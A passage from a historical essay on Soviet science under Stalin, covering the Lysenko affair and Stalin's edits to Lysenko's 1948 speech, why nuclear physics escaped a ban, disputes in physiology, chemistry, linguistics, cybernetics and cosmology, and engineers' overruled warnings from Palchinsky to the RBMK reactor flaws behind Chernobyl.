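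If the party had been enforcing Marxism on the sciences, Marr's school should have won. Kojevnikov thinks the consistent element was a procedure that party members knew from their own meetings. Higher officials announced a discussion and invited criticism of some local boss or book. People competed to supply the criticism, and the official in charge decided at the end what it had shown.

The philosophers' discussion came first. In June 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, the Politburo member in charge of ideology, summoned them to discuss a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, the party's head of propaganda. Nobody told them what was wrong with the book. Almost fifty people spoke over more than a week, and each rival group found the faults that suited it. Aleksandrov confessed his mistakes in the expected style, lost his party post three months later and became director of the Institute of Philosophy.

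In March 1948 an editorial in the journal of the Academy of Sciences urged other fields to do the same. Its models included the conferences on competition within species at Moscow University and the Academy, where biologists had criticized Lysenko. So five months before the ban, an official campaign was holding up attacks on him as an example, which suggests that the party had no settled policy on heredity.

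On 10 April Andrei Zhdanov's son Yuri, the propaganda official who had criticized Lysenko, said in a lecture that Soviet biology had two schools, that both had achievements and that nobody should have a monopoly. Lysenko was not invited, but Kojevnikov writes that he listened in secret, while Medvedev says that a supporter gave him the text. A week later Lysenko wrote to Stalin. Although he was the most powerful man in Soviet biology, he described himself as a loyal scientist outside the party whose small school was under constant attack from the biological authorities. In May he told the agriculture minister that he was ready to resign as president of VASKhNIL.

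Geneticists had also been appealing to the party. In the mid-1940s Anton Zhebrak, who worked for a time in the propaganda department, wrote to the Central Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was harming Soviet science's reputation among the Western Allies. He also asked for a second institute of genetics, which he hoped to direct. His argument was a good one in 1945 but had become dangerous by 1948. In Kojevnikov's account, scientists on every side framed their quarrels in whatever political terms were current. Propaganda officials received far more such letters than they could take seriously.

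Krementsov sees the same campaign as an attempt by the party to take complete control of science. Kojevnikov's reading fits the variety of outcomes better, and it explains why the ban came in 1948, when the campaign gave both sides an opening. But it does little to explain why Stalin, as referee, chose Lysenko. It also makes the result in biology look more open than it was. Kojevnikov describes the VASKhNIL session as a test that Lysenko had to pass before the party would confirm its support. But according to Medvedev, Stalin had instructed Lysenko before the session opened to tell the delegates that the Central Committee had approved his report.

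Stalin had made up his mind two months earlier. At a meeting on 31 May, according to a minister's diary, he said that party members could not hold personal opinions on such matters, only the party's. He said that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and as a man and that someone had to keep him under control, but that destroying him would help Zhebrak and his friends. Stalin also believed, Medvedev writes, that each science needed a single leading authority, as each branch of industry did. He hoped that Lysenko would do for biology what Igor Kurchatov, the head of the atomic project, was doing for physics. That view ruled out Yuri Zhdanov's two schools, regardless of which was right.

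### What Stalin crossed out

In the early 1990s the historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found the draft of Lysenko's 1948 speech in the party archives, with Stalin's handwritten corrections. Lysenko had kept it in his office for years to show visitors. Stalin had gone through all 49 pages. The table lists the main changes that Medvedev reports from Esakov and Rossianov's work.

| Lysenko's draft | Stalin's correction |
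|---|---|
| The title referred to "Soviet" biological science. | He deleted "Soviet". |
| A whole section attacked the false basis of "bourgeois biology". | He deleted the section. |
| All science is class science. | He wrote in the margin: "Ha, ha, ha ... and mathematics? And Darwin?" |
| "Bourgeois world view" | "Idealist world view" |
| "Bourgeois genetics" | "Reactionary genetics" |
| Lysenko criticized Morgan and the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen. | He asked about Weismann, and Lysenko added twelve paragraphs against him. |
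| Lysenko defended the inheritance of acquired characteristics. | He kept this and added that the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than the Weismannists. |

Stalin's corrections count against the view that he banned genetics because he considered it the science of the wrong class. He removed that charge wherever he found it, and he thought the general principle that science has a class character was funny. Roll-Hansen concludes that Stalin cared about whether Lysenko's claims were valid for everyone, and was confident that foreign scientists would one day accept them. Medvedev adds that the atomic bomb had shown Stalin how much science done under capitalism could achieve. In March 1946 the government had tripled the science budget.

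Stalin's joke about mathematics probably shows what he thought, because he wrote it in the margin, where only Lysenko and a few others would see it. The deletions are weaker evidence. The Soviet government published the proceedings in English, German and other languages, and Stalin may have cut "bourgeois" to avoid putting off foreign readers.

Stalin's Lamarckism also looks sincere. Young and Medvedev both trace it to an article he wrote in 1906, when he was a young revolutionary with no responsibility for agriculture. The article said that neo-Lamarckism was replacing neo-Darwinism, and offered this as proof of a law of dialectics. His belief was therefore connected to his Marxism, though it seems that the Lamarckism came first and Marxism gave him a reason to like it. This connection does not explain Lysenko's doctrine, because Lysenko's followers had begun to abandon natural selection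 before the article reappeared in Stalin's collected works in 1946.

Sincere belief did not stop Stalin from using the speech for other purposes. He replaced "bourgeois" with "idealist" and "reactionary", which were hardly more scientific. Calling genetics bourgeois meant that it served the wrong people, while calling it idealist meant that it treated heredity as immaterial, which was false but at least a claim about nature. Neither charge gave anyone a reason to test genetics in the field. The geneticists still lost their jobs, and the new vocabulary spread quickly. Within three weeks of the session, Sergei Vavilov was promising to rid the Academy of "reactionary-idealistic biology", a phrase that combined Stalin's two replacements.

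The speech was also part of a power struggle among Stalin's subordinates. Georgii Malenkov, who brought Lysenko to the Kremlin, was Andrei Zhdanov's chief rival. Dmitrii Shepilov, who had approved Yuri Zhdanov's lecture, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin blamed the older men for it and pointed his pipe at Andrei Zhdanov. That July Malenkov took over the party Secretariat from Andrei Zhdanov. Medvedev thinks that Malenkov and the police chief Beria exploited the Lysenko affair to bring Zhdanov down. Kojevnikov says it is hard to tell whether the lecture weakened Zhdanov or his weakness helped Lysenko. Of these men, only Stalin seems to have been much interested in heredity.

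### Loyalty and competence

Another kind of explanation does not depend on beliefs. Rulers who fear their subordinates may prefer a mediocre one they can trust. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this idea mathematically in the paper "Dictators and Their Viziers", and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

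An able subordinate is useful for the same reason that he is dangerous. Someone who understands the state well can run it well, and can also judge which rival is strong enough to be worth joining. In a simplified version of the problem, the ruler chooses the weaker adviser when

(extra risk of betrayal) × (cost of betrayal) > (gain in competence).

Suppose an able adviser's work is worth 100 to a ruler and a weaker adviser's is worth 70. The able adviser has a 5% chance of betraying the ruler, the weaker one has a 1% chance, and the ruler would lose 1,000 if betrayed. Choosing the able adviser gains the ruler 30 in work but adds an expected loss of 40 from betrayal (4% of 1,000), so the ruler picks the weaker one. For a more secure ruler, the extra risk might be only 2%. The added expected loss would then be 20, and the ruler should pick the able adviser. The two choices are equal when the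 extra risk is 3%. These numbers are invented, but in general insecure rulers give up more competence for loyalty.

This calculation also includes only what matters to the ruler. If a bad agronomist leaves peasants with far less bread but does the ruler little harm, the ruler gains little from a competent one, and even a slight extra risk outweighs that gain.

In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called the model a "toy model" that shows roughly how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. That description is fair, and the model fits Lysenko badly.

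The able advisers in the model are people such as ministers and generals, but Vavilov was a plant scientist who commanded no troops and could not have overthrown Stalin. Even if choosing him over Lysenko had raised the risk of a coup by one in ten thousand, the expected loss in the example above would have been 0.1, against a gain of 30. By this reasoning, Stalin should have kept Vavilov and given him a bigger budget.

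The model also assumes that the ruler knows who is competent. Stalin seems to have thought that Lysenko was right about heredity and the geneticists were wrong. If he thought Lysenko more competent than Vavilov, he did not have to choose between competence and trust. His remark of May 1948 complicates this a little, because it shows that he knew Lysenko had made scientific mistakes and supported him anyway. But he also said that he expected to correct those mistakes by supervision, and he had just written to Lysenko with advice about where to sow wheat.

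The trade-off fits scientists better if we replace betrayal with public contradiction. An honest expert will not lead a coup, but may well say in public that a policy has failed. Suppose that the able adviser has a 50% chance of doing this and the weaker one a 5% chance, and that each contradiction does the ruler 80 units of harm. The able adviser then brings 36 more units of expected harm, which again exceeds the gain of 30. A contradiction is much less harmful than a betrayal in the original model, but much more likely.

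This version describes the dismissals of 1948 fairly well, since Kaftanov's order removed lecturers for failing to teach the doctrine, however good they were. It does not describe the geneticists of the early 1930s, who hardly contradicted anyone and had already bent their own forecasts to suit the party. They were nearly as obedient as Lysenko and knew more biology, but their promises were not as good as his.

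### How people use the word now

As early as the late 1940s, Muller, Theodosius Dobzhansky and their colleague Leslie Dunn compared the Soviet ban with American creationists' rejection of evolution. Roll-Hansen, reviewing a study of the three men, notes that the comparison was unpopular and that they were accused of arrogance and elitism.

Since then, "Lysenkoism" has become a general term of abuse for putting ideology above evidence, and people on both sides of American politics use it. On the left, a post on Lawyers, Guns & Money treats as familiar a Lysenkoism in which President Trump takes control of science to serve the Republican Party. The post mentions this sense only to distinguish it from the Russian revival, which is an actual return to Lysenko's biology.

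The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, defines Lysenkoism as "the purposeful bending of science in service of ideology." It sees a trend towards Lysenkoism in American leftists' views on gender and their Covid-19 restrictions, and a much worse case in China's "zero Covid" lockdowns, but says that elections can check the trend in a democracy.

That definition would fit a politician who knowingly overrides the evidence, but it would not obviously cover Stalin, who laughed at the idea of class science and sincerely believed that Lysenko was right.

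## Why were Soviet nuclear physicists spared?

The party condemned genetics in August 1948 and planned a large meeting about physics for March 1949. The meeting never took place, and Soviet physicists went on using quantum mechanics and relativity. The usual explanation is that Stalin needed an atomic bomb. That is probably right in general, but the evidence for the best-known story about it is weak. Several sciences that had little to do with weapons also escaped a ban.

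### Why physics looked vulnerable

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and the particles inside them, usually predicts only the probability of a result. Niels Bohr taught that an electron behaves as a wave or as a particle depending on the experiment. In relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, two observers moving past each other measure different lengths and times. Lenin had insisted in a 1909 book that matter exists independently of anyone who observes it, so critics called both theories "idealist", the same charge that Stalin wrote into Lysenko's speech against genetics.

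Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks the critics had a logical case, despite lacking good physical arguments, because the philosophy that came with the new theories was not dialectical materialism. Physicists had to work hard to make it look as if it was. He also notes that there were physicists and philosophers on both sides.

Some of the quarrel was about words. Physicists say an electron and its antiparticle "annihilate" when they meet and turn into radiation. Energy is conserved, but the word suggested that matter could cease to exist. Tomilin, in *Физика vs идеология в СССР* ("Physics versus ideology in the USSR"), argues that this kind of pressure did some good when it corrected misleading language, and that physicists wrongly took every philosophical criticism as an attack on the theories themselves.

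An institutional feud also divided the physicists. Professors at Moscow University resented the Academy institutes' control of the journals and most of the privileges. In 1944 the university's physicists passed over the theorist Igor Tamm, an Academy man, for the chair he had founded before the war. Academicians protested to the minister and got their own candidates appointed in 1946, but they lasted less than a year. After Lysenko's victory, the university physicists saw a chance to attack their Academy rivals.

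### The meeting planned for March 1949

In November 1948 the ministry of higher education drafted a letter to Malenkov complaining that physicists did not criticize idealism and asking to hold a conference about it. Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy, was to sign it with the minister, Kaftanov. Vavilov added a line giving the Academy's physicists a part in the conference. Kojevnikov thinks he wanted to prevent a repeat of the VASKhNIL session, which Vavilov had sat through in silence as an honorary guest. Lysenko had prepared that session in secret, which left the Academy no time to respond.

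The party Secretariat approved the plan on 31 January 1949 and set the dates for 21–26 March. By then the official topic was physics teaching, a harmless subject, and the organizers had dropped a speech on "the struggle against idealism". But the organizing committee rehearsed the discussion in 41 long sessions over three months, and the university's side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. A campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jewish, had reached its climax with an editorial in *Pravda* on 28 January, and within a week a university physicist was making accusations of cosmopolitanism in the committee.

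The committee found Vavilov's draft lecture "narrative rather than militant", so he reluctantly sharpened it. Nobody could save Yakov Frenkel, because his accusers quoted his own 1931 polemics against dialectical materialism.

By mid-March the committee had booked a hall, printed invitations for 600 people and sent the party a draft resolution. The draft accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of grovelling before the West, Piotr Kapitsa of cosmopolitanism, and Frenkel and Moisei Markov of spreading idealist views. It also asked for new editorial boards at the journals and more money and graduate students for the universities, but it did not condemn quantum mechanics or relativity. Kojevnikov concludes that the meeting would have rearranged the hierarchy of Soviet physics without banning any theory.

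Accounts that compare the conference to the 1948 session assume a harsher outcome than the draft resolution proposed. Pescali (2017), in *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, writes that the conference was supposed to reject both theories for good. The draft resolution is better evidence than this popular article, which gives no sources. But the draft could still have changed, since Stalin had rewritten Lysenko's speech a few days before the geneticists heard it.

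### How good is the story about Kurchatov?

The conference planned for 21 March did not take place. According to physicists' folklore, Igor Kurchatov, who directed the atomic project, had warned his political supervisor, the police chief Beria, that the bomb depended on quantum mechanics and relativity. In the version that Kurchatov's deputy Igor Golovin told another physicist, Kurchatov said this when Beria suggested purging both theories, and Beria told Stalin. Pescali adds that Stalin cancelled the conference five days before it was due to open, and that Landau later called the physicists' survival the first successful case of nuclear deterrence.

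David Holloway accepts the story in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the project, and writes that the bomb "saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". Kojevnikov found no document to support the story and gives reasons to doubt it. Nobody could argue, even unofficially, that true philosophy might harm true physics. Kurchatov's position was insecure because he had not yet shown that he could build a bomb. And the party Secretariat made the final decision.

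These objections vary in strength. Kurchatov was certainly subordinate to Beria. *Sobolev of the Euler School* (Kutateladze, 2008) quotes a letter of February 1947 in which Kurchatov asked Beria's permission to show his own deputy, the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, all the secret documents on the project. But a private warning might not have left a document, and Beria had good reason to listen to one because he was responsible for the bomb.

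A bigger difficulty is that the warning in the story doesn't match the threat. Kurchatov's physics was sound. When a plutonium nucleus splits, the pieces have slightly less mass than the original, and the lost mass *m* appears as energy according to *E = mc²*. One gram of lost mass gives about 90 trillion joules, equivalent to some 21,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly the yield of the bomb that the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949. But the draft resolution threatened people and left the formula alone. Landau's group was doing calculations for the bomb, so a warning that the project could not spare such people would have made more sense than a lecture on relativity.

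Other historians have suggested that the party called off the meeting for secrecy, or because the Academy's physicists had prevailed in the committee's last sessions. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which still denounced Landau and Ioffe.

The bomb could have protected physics without any such conversation. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) uses extensive material to show that physicists relied on the weapons project to fend off philosophical attacks throughout the 1940s and 1950s. Vizgin believes this saved physics from the fate of biology. Late in 1948, Time magazine was already reporting that the Soviet Union had left its physicists alone because it needed them for the bomb, but that the press had now begun to attack them too.

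That report also shows that the bomb project gave physicists only weak protection. The atomic project had been Beria's top priority since 1945, yet the Secretariat still approved the conference, and the committee spent three months preparing charges. If everyone had known that physics was untouchable, the university physicists would hardly have bothered. Most likely, the bomb limited how far an attack could go, and nobody knew the limit in advance.

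### Five other sciences

In the summer of 1950 the Academy of Sciences and the Academy of Medical Sciences held a joint session to make physiologists follow the teaching of Ivan Pavlov, who had explained behaviour by reflexes that an animal acquires through experience. Speakers accused Leon Orbeli, Piotr Anokhin, Ivane Beritashvili and others of departing from it. They criticised Anokhin partly for his work on how the nervous system uses the results of an action to correct the next one, a good idea that didn't fit easily into Pavlov's scheme. Orbeli had been Pavlov's pupil and had headed the Military Medical Academy, but he still lost his posts. Physiology remained legal, but its quality fell while everyone had to quote Pavlov. The Academy of Sciences gave Orbeli an institute again in 1956.

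In chemistry, the dispute was over resonance theory, which the American chemist Linus Pauling developed to deal with molecules that no single structural diagram describes. The usual diagram of benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, alternates single and double bonds, but experiments show six equal bonds of intermediate length. Pauling treated the molecule as a blend of two diagrams, neither of which exists on its own. Soviet critics objected that a materialist theory cannot be built from fictitious structures. A conference in 1951 condemned the theory, and two of its main Soviet supporters, Yakov Syrkin and Mirra Diatkina, lost posts. But the chemists also rejected Gennadii Chelintsev, who had led the attack, offered a theory of his own and hoped to play Lysenko's part in chemistry.

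The linguist Nikolai Marr taught that language belongs to a social class and that all languages grew from four original syllables. His followers ran Soviet linguistics after his death in 1934. The Georgian linguist Arnold Chikobava wrote to Stalin against them, and Stalin reportedly kept him at dinner from nine in the evening until seven in the morning and took notes. In June 1950, Stalin defeated the school with an essay in *Pravda*. He wrote that science cannot develop without a "conflict of opinions", although he had helped to end one in biology less than two years earlier.

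The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication, in 1948. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat compares a room's temperature with the set temperature and acts on the difference. A 1954 Soviet philosophical dictionary called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience for treating animals, societies and machines alike. The 1955 reprint dropped the entry. That year Sobolev, Kurchatov's former deputy, joined the mathematician Aleksei Liapunov and the military computing specialist Anatolii Kitov in defending cybernetics in the main philosophical journal. Wiener's book appeared in Russian in 1958. Soviet engineers had been building computers throughout, though the early hostility probably slowed them.

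**Cosmology.** Light from distant galaxies is redder than it should be. Western astronomers explained this by the expansion of the universe, and some concluded that the universe had a beginning. Friedrich Engels had held that it was infinite and eternal, and Andrei Zhdanov said in June 1947 that scientists such as the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître were reviving a fairy tale about creation from nothing. Pope Pius XII made this suspicion look reasonable in 1951 when he claimed that the theory supported Genesis. Kragh (2012), in *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism*, finds no ban and no postwar purge of astronomers, because the party cared much less about cosmology than about genetics. But a conference in Leningrad in December 1948 told astronomers to find another explanation for the redder light, and they mostly avoided the subject. From 1934 to 1958, no Soviet scientist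 published the kind of model of the whole universe that Western cosmologists debated.

| Field | What critics attacked | Who protected it | How soon failure would show | Did the military need it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Genes and chance mutation | Some party officials, until 1948 | Over years, and weather could take the blame | No | Ban in 1948 |
| Physics | "Idealism" in quantum mechanics and relativity | Academy physicists, perhaps Beria | On the day of the test | Yes | Meeting cancelled, theories kept |
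| Physiology | Departures from Pavlov | Nobody strong enough | Over years | Partly, for medicine | Leaders lost posts in 1950 |
| Chemistry | Resonance theory | Most chemists, against Chelintsev | Slowly, since other methods remained | Chemistry yes, this theory hardly | Theory condemned in 1951 |
| Linguistics | Comparative method, then Marr's school | Stalin | Probably never | No | Comparative method restored in 1950 |
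| Cybernetics | Comparing minds with machines | Military engineers and mathematicians | Within a few years, in computing | Yes | Condemned, then adopted from 1955 |
| Cosmology | An expanding universe with a beginning | Nobody | Never, in practice | No | No ban, but little research until about 1960 |

### Which explanation fits best?

Military need is the explanation that fits best. The army and the bomb project needed physics and cybernetics, and both fields survived. Of the other five fields, only linguistics was in better shape afterward than before. Cosmology also depends on relativity, but the Soviet textbooks by Landau and Evgenii Lifshitz included the equations for an expanding universe as mathematics, and Soviet astronomers did not present them as a description of the real one. So relativity fared differently depending on what people used it for.

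Linguistics does not fit, because no general needed it, but the method that foreign scholars used won because Stalin had decided it was right. Cosmology fits only partly, since astronomers lost a subject but kept their jobs even though no weapons work protected them. Orbeli's fall shows that rank in military medicine was not enough to protect a scientist. Seven cases are also too few to prove much, especially when the "need" column depends partly on hindsight.

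How quickly a failure shows seems to matter less than one might expect. A bomb that does not explode is an obvious failure, but Lysenko's branching wheat had also failed at its first harvest, and Stalin saw the figures. The difference was that Lysenko promised better wheat sooner and without genetics, while none of the critics at Moscow University promised a bomb without quantum mechanics. The Americans had shown in 1945 that a bomb built on foreign physics worked, and the Soviet project was copying a design from the spy Klaus Fuchs. A ruler will find it hard to punish the only people who can deliver a result he wants, unless a rival offers the same result with fewer conditions.

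### Strong science under repression

Soviet science advanced after 1948 despite repression, which Kojevnikov has called "the main paradox of Soviet science". At Vavilov's institute in the early 1930s, his student Pavel Cherenkov exposed a liquid to gamma rays instead of light and noticed an unfamiliar glow. Tamm and Ilia Frank explained it in 1937, the worst year of the purge, and the three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1958.

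Money is part of the answer. After the war, the state treated scientists as an elite alongside party officials, managers and officers, and a 1946 decree raised their salaries and privileges along with research spending. Kojevnikov points out that under Stalin such privileges always brought more danger. A government can fund laboratories generously while terrorizing some of the people in them, and total output may still grow.

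Practical work also made scientists' positions more secure. Neretin (2017), in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders*, notes that many Soviet pure mathematicians also worked on aircraft and other technology, which won favour for mathematics and gave them jobs outside mathematical institutions. In 1936 *Pravda* attacked Nikolai Luzin, the Academy's leading mathematician, and several of his former students joined in. He lost his position as head of the field but kept his seat in the Academy, and research continued. Sobolev wrote his most important book on pure mathematics while working in the atomic laboratory.

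Terror may also have steered gifted students away from biology or economics and into subjects that officials could not easily judge. That would help explain the strength of Soviet mathematics, but it would also mean that mathematics succeeded partly by drawing talent from other fields.

Kragh cites the paradox when he argues that Lysenkoism should not be treated as typical of how science and ideology interacted in the Soviet Union, and he refers to Krementsov and Kojevnikov for the same view. Besides the five great disputes that drew Stalin's attention, Kojevnikov counts hundreds of smaller ones in which politicians took little or no part. Some did great damage, some did a little good and many made no difference. In most fields, critics could get individuals removed from their posts or make a topic risky to work on. Biology was the only field in which the party banned a whole established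 science and gave one man's doctrine a monopoly.

The argument is right that Lysenkoism's outcome was unusual, and it should make us wary of assuming that political interference always ends as it did in biology. But Stalin had the final say in all of these fields, as was normal in Soviet science. Chemists could reject Chelintsev in 1951 because Stalin had not backed him, and physicists could not have rejected one of their critics if Stalin had chosen to back him.

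### What the protection did not cover

The protection covered the physicists' scientific work but left them little freedom. It did not exist in the 1930s. The police arrested Boris Gessen, the deputy director of Vavilov's institute and a defender of relativity, in 1936 and shot him, and Landau spent a year in prison. After the war, Kapitsa complained to Stalin about the way Beria ran the bomb project, left it, and lost his institute in 1946. Stalin is often said to have remarked that they should leave the physicists in peace because "we can always shoot them later". This is no better attested than the story about Kurchatov, but it describes the physicists' position fairly well.

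Physicists still could not speak freely about philosophy after the bomb had worked. Tomilin writes that Vavilov went on the offensive in 1949, arguing in lectures that physics should lead philosophy. Officials judged one of these lectures, given that summer to heads of Marxist philosophy departments, to be ideologically mistaken, and it was not published in full until 2015. Attacks on "Einsteinianism" grew fiercer in 1952 and faded only after Stalin's death. Physicists were still defending themselves in these years, though they later had enough standing to shelter some geneticists in their institutes.

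Secrecy cut the physicists off from colleagues. In May 1946, theorists at Vavilov's institute asked for international conferences and foreign travel. A year later, the state treated two medical researchers' attempt to publish a book in America as selling secrets, and Vavilov told the Academy that giving valuable findings to a possible enemy was unpatriotic. Bukharin and Karpyuk's *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* describes how secrecy rules spread to every branch of research and provoked hidden opposition among scientists.

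Physicists could not choose their work either. In early 1949, while the committee was still collecting charges for the March conference, Beria personally offered the young theorist Andrei Sakharov a transfer from Vavilov's institute to a secret weapons bureau. According to sakharov.space, a website about his life, he could not refuse. In March 1950 he moved to Sarov, 500 kilometres from Moscow, which the physicists called "the Installation".

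## Were engineers' safety warnings overruled as well?

Yes, Soviet officials overruled engineers in the 1920s and again in the 1970s and 1980s, and in one case the result was the explosion at Chernobyl. Political doctrine played a large part in the 1920s but a small one at Chernobyl. In 1986, American managers overruled a warning about a space shuttle, though they had no official doctrine to defend.

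Safety warnings are also harder to test than Lysenko's claims about wheat, which anyone could check by sowing the wheat and weighing the harvest. The disaster an engineer warns of may be rare, so every year without one seems to prove the engineer wrong.

### Palchinsky and the engineers' trials

Peter Palchinsky, the subject of historian Loren Graham's *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer*, was a prominent engineer who advised the Soviet government on some of its first great industrial projects. According to American Heritage's *Why The Soviet Union Died*, a short notice of the book, Palchinsky wanted a thorough study of each project's economic and human costs and of the alternatives, but the party wanted its orders followed.

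*Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, a Christian Science Monitor review of the same book, describes three of the projects. The government built the world's largest steel mill at Magnitogorsk, which had no coal and no access by water. It built the largest hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper, in a thinly populated area with plenty of coal. The canal from Leningrad to the White Sea was too shallow for ocean-going ships. These are mostly faults of planning, but many workers also died of exposure and disease. Stalin accepted the deaths to get the projects built, while Palchinsky thought them irrational, inefficient and unjust.

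The police arrested the engineer Peter Palchinsky in 1928 as the alleged head of an "Industrial Party" and secretly shot him on 24 May 1929. He had no trial, according to Science Musings' *Martyred by technology run amok*. Digging on the White Sea canal began only in 1931, so he cannot have warned about that work, but the canal supports his general case for studying projects before building them.

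The state charged him with trying to overthrow the government and restore capitalism. As in Vavilov's case, it did not cite his professional advice, so we can only infer that the advice led to his death. The police were arresting many other engineers. At the Shakhty trial of 1928, the state accused engineers from the Donbas coal mines of sabotage. At the Industrial Party trial in late 1930, leading engineers confessed to belonging to a conspiracy whose supposed leader had been dead for eighteen months.

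These trials made it dangerous for engineers to speak up or to keep quiet. The police could charge them with sabotage if a machine they had approved broke, and officials could also call it sabotage if they warned that it would break. Executed Today, a history blog, reprints a bitterly ironic account of railway engineers in the 1930s who protested that the rolling stock would break down when Lazar Kaganovich, the commissar for railways, ordered much heavier loads. Officials called them "limiters", and the police shot them. The passage gives no names or numbers, so it is weak evidence for the details, but it is consistent with the trials. An engineer's safest course was probably to do what the plan required and have someone more senior sign for it.

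By the 1980s Soviet engineers could report alarming findings in official letters without fear of being shot, and several did so about a reactor.

### Two flaws in the RBMK reactor

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet type that ran on uranium in a large block of graphite. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), an International Atomic Energy Agency report often called INSAG-7, is the fullest account of the reactor's flaws in English. It includes a report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. The commission worked for the nuclear regulator, which might have preferred to blame the designers, but it also criticized the regulators for approving the reactor.

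When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which split other nuclei. Slow neutrons do this best, and in an RBMK the graphite slows them. Water flowing past the fuel carries off heat and absorbs some of the neutrons. When the water boils, the steam bubbles, or voids, absorb hardly any. More steam means more neutrons and more power, and more power makes more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so boiling weakens the reaction.

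The size of the effect matters because roughly half a percent of neutrons come out seconds late. While the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, its power changes slowly enough for people and machines to respond. If each generation of neutrons is larger than the last by more than the delayed share, the reaction can grow without them. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second and each is 1% larger than the last, the power grows about 21,000-fold in one second.

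The designers calculated that if an RBMK lost all its cooling water, its reactivity would briefly rise by twice the delayed neutron share and the reactor would then shut itself down. Calculations in 1980 and 1985 gave a rise of five times the delayed share, with no shutdown. Measurements that began in 1973 at the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, gave a similar result. With fresh fuel and 211 extra absorbers in the core, boiling slightly weakened the reaction. As the fuel aged and the staff removed absorbers, boiling came to strengthen the reaction, eventually by about five times the delayed share. The designers had chosen to burn the fuel for a long time because it was cheaper.

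**The control rods.** Operators slow a reactor by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Under each RBMK absorber hung a length of graphite, so that a raised rod left graphite in its channel instead of water, which also absorbs neutrons. But the graphite was shorter than the 7-metre core, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so they took about three seconds to clear the water and 18 seconds to insert fully.

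In an emergency, the operator pressed a button that lowered all the rods into the core. Whether this slowed the reactor at once depended on how far the rods were already in. Researchers worked out after the accident that the button slowed the reaction strongly if the equivalent of about 30 rods was in the core. With 15, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for eight seconds.

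The first draft of the design in 1965 did not have this flaw, because its absorbers and graphite sections covered the full height of the core. By the final version, the designers had shortened most absorbers to 5 metres and cut the number of emergency rods from 68 to 21.

On the night of 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could keep powering the pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of thermal power but did so at about 200, with nearly all the control rods raised. The IAEA's experts are not certain what started the power surge, but they think the descending rods probably made a decisive contribution.

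### Who knew, and who was told

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first Leningrad reactor released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. But in May 1976 a commission of the ministry that designed the reactors asked for new calculations and a faster shutdown system that could overcome the effect of sudden boiling. Shteynberg's commission inferred that the ministry's experts did not believe the official explanation. This is convincing, because a faulty channel would be a reason to inspect the other channels, not to redesign the shutdown system.

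The ministry did switch to slightly richer fuel and add automatic controls that made it easier to keep the power even. But it did not add the fast shutdown system, and nobody told the people running the other RBMK plants what had really happened at Leningrad.

Engineers observed the rod flaw in November and December 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's physics, wrote that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction in some conditions, and that a closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many the operators could raise completely.

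On 2 February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to other organizations and all the RBMK plants that it would limit the number of fully raised rods to 150 and require the others to stay at least half a metre inside the core. This would not have been enough at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which had 211 rods. The other 61 would have had to be only half a metre into the seven-metre core, equal to about four fully inserted rods, and the operating rules already required a shutdown at 15.

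Even this weak limit never came into force. The IAEA's experts write that the matter was apparently forgotten. The plants had received a letter, but their operating rules did not change, and the operators did not learn that raising too many rods could make the emergency button dangerous. They thought the minimum number of rods was meant to keep the power even across the core. They ran below that minimum for hours before the accident, and the IAEA's experts still criticize them for this and for changing the test on the spot.

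The designers may have known about the flaw even earlier. In February 1977 the chief designer proposed sending extra absorbers into the bottom of the core during a shutdown, which would have counteracted it. Shteynberg's commission presents this as a remedy for the rod problem. If that was its purpose, the designers knew about the problem almost seven years before the tests. Most plants, including Chernobyl's fourth reactor, did not adopt the proposal.

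### Why nobody fixed it in time

Cost and difficulty explain only part of the delay. Less than six weeks after the explosion, officials announced that the plants were to add absorbers, double the minimum from 15 rods to 30 and keep the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Redesigning the rods was a large job, but keeping them 1.2 metres in mostly meant resetting the switches that stopped them at the top.

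One reason was that the designers thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. They also lacked good tools for checking, since Soviet computing was poor and three-dimensional models of the whole core became available only shortly before the accident. This limitation was real, but the 1983 tests showed without a computer model that the rods were dangerous.

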